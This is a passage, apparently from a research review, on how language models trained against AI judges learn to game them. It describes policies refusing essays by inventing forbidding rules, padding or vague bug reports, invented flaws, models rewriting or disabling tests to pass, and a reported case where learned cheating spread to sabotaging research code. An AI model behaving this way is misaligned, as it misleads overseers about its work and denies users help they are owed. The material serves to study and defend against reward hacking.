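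*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a detector to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The training uses no labels and instead distils a language model's own judgements. On ProcessBench, the detector beat the same kind of judge used directly, with an F1 of 0.58 against 0.50 on school problems and 0.43 against 0.29 on olympiad problems. The detector had trained on the test solutions, though without their labels, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

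### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Training can reinforce bad reasons if it rewards only the verdict, and wrong verdicts if it rewards only how persuasive the reasons are. Two projects combine these rewards in different ways.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it. Experts had scored the training proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal errors. The first version of the reward compared only the scores:

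reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

Here format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. The meta-verifier checks that the reported flaws exist and that they justify the score. Its grade multiplies the reward:

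reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's grade

The grade is 1 if every reported flaw is real and the score fits, 0.5 if some of the flaws are invented, and 0 if all are invented. The table shows how these rules apply to a proof that has one minor error and that the experts scored 0.5.

| Verifier's analysis | Reward without the check | Reward with the check |
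|---|---|---|
| Reports the error, scores 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the error and an invented one, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented error, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports no errors, scores 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When a proof seems to have a minor error that the verifier can't find, the check changes the verifier's best strategy from making up an error to reporting none. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the comparison of scores penalises a missed error, and that penalty is mild for a minor error, while reporting no errors in a proof with a fatal one earns a reward of 0.

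With the check, the average grade of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate. The meta-verifier gave both grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising those grades. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the meta-verifier had learned from expert grades, but expert grades of the final analyses would be better evidence.

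Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues were able to label new proofs without people. They sampled many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier vote several times on each analysis that reported a flaw. If the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it upheld no reported flaw, the proof got a 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

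They also used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and then assesses them. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. A worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the model accurately describes its flaws, and nothing if the model presents it as correct.

DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters, according to Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*. The reward formula doesn't depend on model size, but the developer of a small detector would probably need a larger model to do the checking, which would add an extra call for every rollout.

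Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, worked with models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. Their models compare two answers to a question, write a critique and choose the better answer. Li and colleagues had 60,000 pairs with gold choices, but only 12,000 of them came with a human critique. A larger model turned these critiques into lists of key points that a good critique should make. A helper model, based on the same small model as the one in training, then learned to write such lists for pairs without a human critique, and to label each key point as matched, missing or misstated. The reward is

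−1 for an unreadable output

0 for a wrong choice

1 + λq for a right choice

where λ sets the weight of the critique. If the critique matches m key points, misses u and misstates e, its quality is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, misses one and misstates one gets 6/9, or 0.67. This is an F1 score with precision m / (m + e) and recall m / (m + u + e), where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missed and misstated points.

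A good critique gets no reward if the choice is wrong, because Li and colleagues worry that the model could otherwise learn to collect rewards for critiques while ignoring whether the choice is right. They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every choice in a group is right, that division would turn a tiny difference in q into a large advantage.

If every choice in a group is wrong, the model gets a second try at one of its critiques. It is given the key points and their labels but not the right choice. If it then chooses correctly, the new attempt replaces the old one.

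Average accuracy on seven tests was 69.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 70.3% for the 12-billion-parameter model, compared with 65.9% and 67.4% after GRPO on verdicts alone. To see whether the critiques had also improved, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare them with human critiques and measured the share of correct choices that came with an unreliable critique. For the larger model, that share was 25.8% without q in the reward and 17.1% with it. This is stronger evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 for DeepSeekMath-V2, because GPT-5.5 had no part in the reward.

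DeepSeekMath-V2's check penalises invented flaws but ignores missed ones. In EnGRICH, q falls when a critique misses a key point, but "misstated" applies only to points on the list, so an invented flaw unrelated to those points doesn't lower q. A detector that reports two real bugs and three invented ones could still get full marks for its reasons.

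## How models learn to game a judge

A judge's score depends partly on how good a report is and partly on features that have nothing to do with quality, such as a confident tone or a neat layout. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score is the report's true quality plus bias and noise. Bias is what the judge adds or subtracts because of irrelevant features, and noise is random variation between gradings. A model games its judge when training raises the score by raising the bias. Suppose a detector's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.70, but its true quality, measured against known errors, rises only from 0.45 to 0.50. Noise averages out over many reports, so the rise in bias accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 increase.

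Wang and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, as a growing bias while quality stalls or falls. The detector in this example would not count as reward hacking under their definition, because it improved a little. The wider definition is more useful to a developer, who needs to know that three quarters of the apparent improvement isn't real.

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's bias but not its random errors, because nothing in a report predicts when those will occur. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment it describes, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips, though another model collapsed at 30%. In a different experiment, the grader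 accepted any answer that contained a particular keyword, and the model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader.

A small model can discover such a bias suddenly. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate test jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers judged correct contained the reference answer. The model had found a layout, with headings, bullet points and bold text, that the judge accepted almost regardless of content. Three other models and every other mix of rewards in the project looked normal, so one training run without problems is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

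### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested an obvious remedy, a better judge, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used general instructions, such as writing an essay, and treated gpt-oss-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as the gold standard. They then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, wrote out their reasoning first, after learning to imitate gpt-oss-120B's reasoning.

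Three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the small judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120B scored their answers to 1,000 held-out instructions at intervals during training.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge gamed it. Most eventually got the full 9 points from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120B fell. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120B scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges got high scores from both their own judge and gpt-oss-120B.

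| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120B | Policies' final score from gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each task | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120B, then RL | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120B, then RL | 89.3 | high |

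The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement. They predict training results poorly. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that gpt-oss-120B scored low, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement produced policies that it scored high. Agreement on a fixed set of answers can't show how a judge will score the unusual answers that a policy finds later.

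Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused the task, made up a rule that forbade it, and added text that rated the refusal as correct. These answers were worthless to a user who wanted an essay, but the 120-billion-parameter judge gave them high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this pattern.

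The policy's score from gpt-oss-120B rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policy had learned the strategy. A developer using gpt-oss-120B as an independent check would have mistaken the jump for a breakthrough.

The strategy also worked on a judge not used in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on those prompts. It added invented requirements to the user's request, and its own answer met these requirements while the competing answer did not.

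The Qwen policies did not do as well on the benchmark, so gaming one judge doesn't always carry over to others. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120B also come from the same company and may share weaknesses that another company's judge would not have. Even so, a high score from a second, larger judge does not rule out gaming.

### Gaming a checklist

With a checklist, or rubric, a judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120B as the judge. In a test before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, while gpt-oss-120B wrongly credited about 5% of each.

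Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so most of the apparent new progress was false by the end. With gpt-oss-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

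The panel also consists of language models, but results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support its verdict. The HealthBench score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score of the model trained with gpt-oss-120B was still improving at the end.

The judges' mistakes are easy to picture in a bug report. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type:

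- In 33% of cases, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one, as when a report names the lock but not the call that waits for it.
- In 21%, the answer was merely on the right topic, as when a report mentions "concurrency" and nothing more.
- In 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made.
- In 17%, the main claim was there but a required reason or qualification was missing.

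GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The larger judge gave the policy fewer mistakes to exploit but did not eliminate any one kind.

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward the wrong thing. Even after training with gpt-oss-120B, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while strong judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria give credit for mentioning something, so padding does little to lower the score. In terms of the sum above, this bias comes from the rubric, not from the judge misreading it.

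Some biases grow less. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. These values might lead a judge to reward agreement with the user. After 1,000 steps, the model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played the same values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions.

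### Planting a bias and watching the policy find it

Developers usually can't measure the bias in a judge's score because they don't know the true quality. Wang and colleagues got round this by adding a bias themselves. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric. A second copy checked the answer for one irrelevant feature and gave a bonus if it was there:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

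The difference between the training reward and the rubric score is then exactly what the policy gains from the planted bias. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed layout, and the model's praise of its own answer. Qwen3-4B was trained with each feature once on health questions and once on a set of detailed writing instructions, for eight runs in total.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight cases. Wang and colleagues date the start of gaming to the first step at which the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature have both passed their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common step.

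| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Gaming starts at step | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it, measured early in training. The policy generally found a bias sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that if a feature tends to appear in good answers, training for quality makes it more common too, so the policy collects the bonus more often. This explanation is plausible, though there are only six runs. Good bug reports tend to cite line numbers, quote code and sound definite, so a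 judge's bias toward any of these might be among the first that a detector exploits.

After gaming began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the fixed layout. Qwen3-4B produced that layout only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so the slower rise was probably due to the model's limited ability to produce the layout.

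The damage depended on the planted bias. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise, 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, and 43.2 with a bonus for blessings. The last two models improved slightly even though they had gamed the judge, so a developer who checked only for improvement would have missed the gaming.

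The planted bonus makes the start of gaming visible, but a developer with an ordinary judge has only the outputs and their scores. Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for gaming using only these. It compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures the suspected feature with a short program and narrows down when the feature began to spread. Its estimate of when gaming began was off by 4 to 16 steps in five of the six runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that read the outputs of one step at a time, where a feature such as a blessing looks harmless, missed the gaming in three of the six runs, and giving them the scores did not help. The main comparison includes only runs in which gaming occurred, so it doesn't measure how often false alarms occur.

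Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that doesn't need another judge. They give the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

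### Copying as a way to look faithful

A similar problem arises in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Developers want such a system to be faithful, meaning that the documents support its answers, and copying is an easy way to achieve that. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models exploit faithfulness rewards by copying, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. The paper also cites earlier research on AI search engines, in which answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to readers.

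A detector could game a judge in a similar way by quoting long passages of the code under review. Because the quotations would be accurate, a judge that checks whether the report matches the code would find little wrong with it, even if the report never identifies the bug.

### Which tricks would carry over to new code

A detector could exploit a judge's mistake about one file or a general weakness, such as a preference for long reports. Only the second is likely to affect the detector's work on new code. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared the two kinds of exploit in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that learned to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know".

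One of their graders accepted an arbitrary 35% of all wrong answers, with no pattern for a model to learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, as expected by chance. But when a grader favoured long answers, the model also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

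If detectors behave the same way, an invented bug that a judge happens to accept in one file will do little harm elsewhere, but a vague style or a habit of listing many possible bugs would show up in every report.

### Vague reports

Take a bug that the detector can describe specifically but gets right only 25% of the time. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct specific reports and 5% of wrong ones. The average reward for a specific report is

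0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.275

Suppose the judge accepts 40% of reports that mention only a "possible concurrency problem". These reports earn an average reward of 0.40, so GRPO will tend to make them more common, even though a programmer can't tell from them what to fix.

| Share of reports that are vague | Average judge score | Reports that identify the bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 25% |
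| Half | 0.34 | 12.5% |
| All | 0.40 | 0% |

The judge's score rises by 45% while the detector goes from identifying the bug a quarter of the time to never identifying it. If a report has true quality only when it identifies the bug, the bias grows from 0.025 to 0.40.

The judge in this example is quite accurate on specific reports. A specific report that is right with probability p earns an average reward of 0.05 + 0.9p, which exceeds the 0.40 for a vague report only when p is above about 39%. On an easy bug that the detector gets right 60% of the time, a specific report earns 0.59, so being vague would lower the reward. A detector that can tell easy bugs from hard ones would therefore become vague mainly on the hard ones, where a programmer needs the most help. The developer can remove the incentive by training the detector to be right more often before RL starts, or by making the judge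 accept fewer than 27.5% of vague reports.

The policy also has to write vague reports often enough for RL to reinforce them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses frequencies like this to predict reward hacking before training starts.

### Long lists

A list gives the judge several chances to make a mistake. If the judge compares each item with the one known bug and wrongly accepts 5% of the wrong items, independently of one another, a list of ten wrong items has a 40% chance of at least one false match.

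SWE-check's reward, ½P + R, includes precision, but that does not fully solve the problem. The ten wrong items have an average precision of 0.05 and an average recall of 0.40, so the list's average reward is about 0.43. That is slightly more than the specific report from the previous example gets, which is 1.5 × 0.275, or about 0.41. The scope check does not catch the list, because each item describes only one issue. Clean changes do not alter the comparison, because both strategies get zero reward on them. A judge's mistakes on one list are probably correlated, which would lower the list's average reward.

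Models learn to pad answers when the reward allows it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a method whose reward rises with the number of supported claims in an answer. The model raised its reward by adding claims that were true but irrelevant. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the training labels marked an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. A component that chose among candidate answers learned to prefer long ones that listed several names. Under a strict matching rule, the system's score fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while simpler systems' scores changed by only a few points. That grader was a simple text search, but a judge that looks for a known bug anywhere in a long report could be fooled in the same way.

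### Invented faults

A judge without an answer key has to check each reported fault against the work itself. Inventing a plausible fault may be much easier than finding a real one, and the judge may struggle to refute an invented one if the evidence is spread over several files. If the judge were as lenient as the small judge models that graded answers about solar cells, a detector could earn about half the maximum reward by inventing a fault in everything it reads.

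Giving the judge an answer key makes it harder to game, because an invented fault rarely matches the known bug. But if the key gives only the error's location, the detector can still make up the reason it is an error, as Scout could.

### Silence

A detector can also learn to report nothing. As the calculations for Scout and SWE-check showed, reporting nothing is rewarded when most of the items are clean, even if the gold labels are perfect. A judge that only checks whether the statements in a report are true creates a further problem, because a report with no claims gives it nothing to reject.

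Yue and Vance found a subtler way for models to learn not to answer. Their models earned a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judge was strict and accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Of the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about other former states whose capitals it had known, but it still answered questions about present-day countries.

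The model still knew the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. They also copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. The model refused to answer 31% of the questions about capitals it knew when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. Its overall accuracy and overall rate of "I don't know" did not show these refusals.

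A detector could start missing a whole class of bugs this way. If a judge can't follow how locks work and rejects most correct reports of deadlocks, the detector may stop reporting deadlocks while its overall false-positive rate and average score still look good. This is closer to inheriting the judge's error than exploiting it, but the sum at the start of this section still applies, because the judge's bias on deadlock reports is negative and the detector raises its score by no longer writing them.

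### What developers have seen in detectors

Detectors have shown some of these behaviours, but mostly for other reasons. The verifiers in *Critique to Verify* that marked everything as wrong, and the idea critic that fell back on shortcuts, were trained on gold labels, so there was no judge to game. SWE-check's developers traced its early false alarms to the choice of β and a missing tool.

The closest case is CriticGPT, which was trained against a reward model instead of gold labels. Its longer critiques were more likely to contain the real bug, so a reward for finding that bug could also have encouraged padding. However, McAleese and colleagues' results don't show how many of the flaws it invented came from exploiting the reward model. The grades reported for DeepSeekMath-V2 also don't show that RL had made invented flaws more common before its developers added a check for them.

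The argument that a detector might game a judge with vague reports, long lists or silence therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on experiments with models that answer questions or follow instructions. The argument is strongest for vague reports, because the judges that Mahmoud's team tested often gave credit for being on the right topic or meeting half of a criterion. It is weaker for the elaborate refusals that Liu's team found, because a judge that compares a report with a known bug has a much narrower task than one that rates an essay, and a refusal doesn't describe a bug.

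### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learns to cheat in training can also start to behave badly elsewhere. Its researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and in unrelated tests it also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code. Unlike a small error detector, Anthropic's model was a general one that could act on a computer, had learned about the cheats in advance, and was defeating tests that it could recognise as tests. A detector that drifts towards vague wording may not represent this as cheating, and it can usually do little beyond writing a report. The finding is a stronger reason for caution when the detector is a large agent with access to the code and tests that determine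 its reward.

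## Which weaknesses of a judge are exploited, and when

A developer can test a judge before training by giving it worthless reports and counting how many it accepts. This reveals flaws, but the policy may never exploit most of them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematical problems with two judges, an ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same model fine-tuned as a grader. On answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's recall of correct answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. After about 450 training steps, however, the policy began to earn rewards from the fine-tuned judge by writing a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish.

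The policy trained with the original judge never did this. Yet in separate tests, the original judge accepted 24% of lone symbols and 21% of gibberish, while the fine-tuned judge accepted 30% and 11%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. But writing a single symbol takes no skill, so whether a policy exploits this weakness may depend more on how often it happens to write one than on how strong it is.

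### Exposure

RL can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Exposure is the rate at which the policy produces the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of rollouts per training step gives the number of flawed rollouts rewarded at each step.

Suppose a detector writes 256 reports per step, and some of them have one of three flaws:

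| Pattern | Share of reports | Share the judge accepts | Rewarded reports per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fault | 10% | 5% | 1.28 |
| Vague report | 2% | 40% | 2.05 |
| Single symbol | 0.1% | 90% | 0.23 |

Vague reports receive the most rewards, so RL will probably amplify them first. A researcher could miss this by testing only the judge, which would make the single symbol look most worrying, or by reading only the detector's reports, which would make invented faults look most worrying.

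### Predicting the first exploit

Xuanyi Lyu, Yuezhou Zhao and Qing Qin tested this idea in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November 2026. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved mathematical problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one and gave the only reward, while a hidden program recorded which answers were actually right. The study used seven judges and 14 types of worthless answer known from earlier research, including lone symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims to be correct, fake system messages, and solutions that stopped after the opening words.

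The untrained policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded only about 0.03 such answers per step, too few for RL to amplify in a short run. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns through SFT. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced some with answers containing the patterns, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the data, so every pattern appeared once at each percentage, regardless of how often the judges accepted it. Before RL began, they measured how often each fine-tuned policy wrote each pattern and how often each judge accepted it, and recorded their predictions.

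Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. In 24 of them, four judges graded each version of the policy on hard and on easy problems. Nine runs tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 runs.

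They then ran two smaller experiments. In four runs, they repeated a main run with a rule that rejected one of the patterns. In six others, they planted only two patterns, one more common and the other more acceptable to the judge. Together, these made up 3% to 3.8% of the SFT data. The table shows how often each measure's top-ranked pattern was the one exploited first.

| Measure | Main runs with exploitation | One pattern blocked | Two patterns planted |
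|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

This strongly supports exposure, although the 12 main runs started from only three fine-tuned policies. The six two-pattern runs test it most directly. In two of them, answers that falsely claimed authority made up about 2% of outputs, and the judge accepted 61% of them. Answers that only appeared to give an explanation made up about 0.5% of outputs, but the judge accepted 90% of them. The policy exploited the more common pattern first. However, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs in which the pattern they expected the policy to exploit first had 2.3 to 3.8 times the exposure of the other, so these runs don't show how well exposure distinguishes between patterns with similar exposure.

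Testing the judge alone is still useful. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, the judge's false-positive rate separated the patterns the policy exploited from the rest almost as well as exposure did, scoring 0.937 against 0.974 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Exposure also explains why the two related judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiment fared differently. The fine-tuned judge accepted a particular lone symbol on 63% of problems and a bare opening phrase on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, the only one in which a pattern's exposure was high enough. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but that test could not reveal the problem because a policy's ordinary answers contain almost no lone symbols.

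A more accurate judge is not necessarily easier to exploit. xVerify, a judge with 98.5% accuracy, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. The wording of a test string also matters, because a judge's acceptance rate for one string can differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for strings of the same type. A developer should therefore test a judge on the policy's own outputs.

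### When exploitation starts

In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern that would have earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per step at the start. The patterns it did exploit had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation began. Exploitation seems to need a few hundred rewarded examples, so a pattern that collects them twice as fast is exploited in about half the time. Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts exploitation will start at about step 138 for a pattern with two rewards per step and about step 67 for one with four. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation began earlier than the curve predicted but within the predicted ranges, which were as wide as step 44 to step 153 in one case.

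The training settings also affect the timing. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs in which models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters could cheat on programming problems. Some policies that cheated more often before RL took longer to reach the point where half their rollouts cheated. That point came earlier with more rollouts per problem, and it also changed with the learning rate and the order of the problems. Chance had a large effect too, as predictions of the typical onset in five runs, based on five other runs with identical settings, were off by an average of 23.5%. The results on exposure compare patterns within a single run, where the settings are the same for every pattern, so these findings don't contradict them. But a developer should trust a ranking of patterns by exposure more than a predicted onset.

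Exposure predicts only which pattern is exploited first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other planted pattern later took over, after 10, 20 and 130 steps. Once most outputs in a GRPO group contain a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, outputs with a pattern that it accepts 90% of the time earn an above-average reward in expectation, and that pattern starts to spread. In a long run, the flaw that the judge accepts most often could therefore become the main problem, if the policy still produces it occasionally.

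### Hard inputs

The policy exploited its judge only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns expected to earn 9.4 rewards per step did not spread.

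The advantage formula explains most of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted about two thirds of answers to easy problems, so an accepted answer there had an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. The advantage of an accepted exploit was therefore about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

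The rejected copies of an exploit matter as well, because they get negative advantages. If a judge accepts a pattern with probability a and answers in general with probability q, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a pattern with a = 0.61, this is about 1.0 when q is 0.20 and about −0.06 when q is 0.64. The policy gains nothing by switching to the exploit on easy problems, because honest work earns at least as much reward.

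This also partly explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the pattern with the highest predicted exposure 30% of the time, hardly more than the 26% for all answers, so the pattern had almost no average advantage and didn't spread. Accounting for this doesn't fully correct the prediction, because the formula weighted by frequency also predicted the wrong pattern in that run.

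The hard inputs for an error detector are bugs it seldom finds. If the judge rejects every report in a group of wrong reports, the group has no effect on training. But if the judge accepts a single vague report by mistake, that report gets the largest possible advantage. A lenient judge can therefore make it harmful to train on hard bugs, which would only be unhelpful with a good judge.

The hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions, which weakens the evidence on difficulty. The advantages differed by a similar amount within one of the collections, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on that collection alone. Deng and colleagues offer some support from programming, where moving from easy to hard problems during training made cheating worse.

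### Bad examples in the SFT data

Lyu and colleagues planted exploits, but ordinary SFT data can contain them by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file and can also edit the file that tests the solution, so it can pass by rewriting the test.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The filter could not remove them because it used the same test. Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained with RL alone. Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on the filtered examples before RL. After this, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peak. Two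 smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

A model that resists a small dose may not resist a larger one. Llama-3.2-3B was one of the models that stayed below 20%, but it reached about 80% when cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of a fixed set of 2,000 examples. It reached that level sooner with the larger doses. For Qwen2.5-3B, the dose also affected the final level, which was about 19% with a 5% dose and around 50% with the larger doses.

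SFT also seems to determine which exploit a model uses. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated after SFT and RL, it almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target number instead.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect of dose. With their four main judges, the policy exploited the pattern in none of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at a dose of 0.3%, in two at 1.2% and in seven at 4.0%. This trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because all nine cases came from only four patterns.

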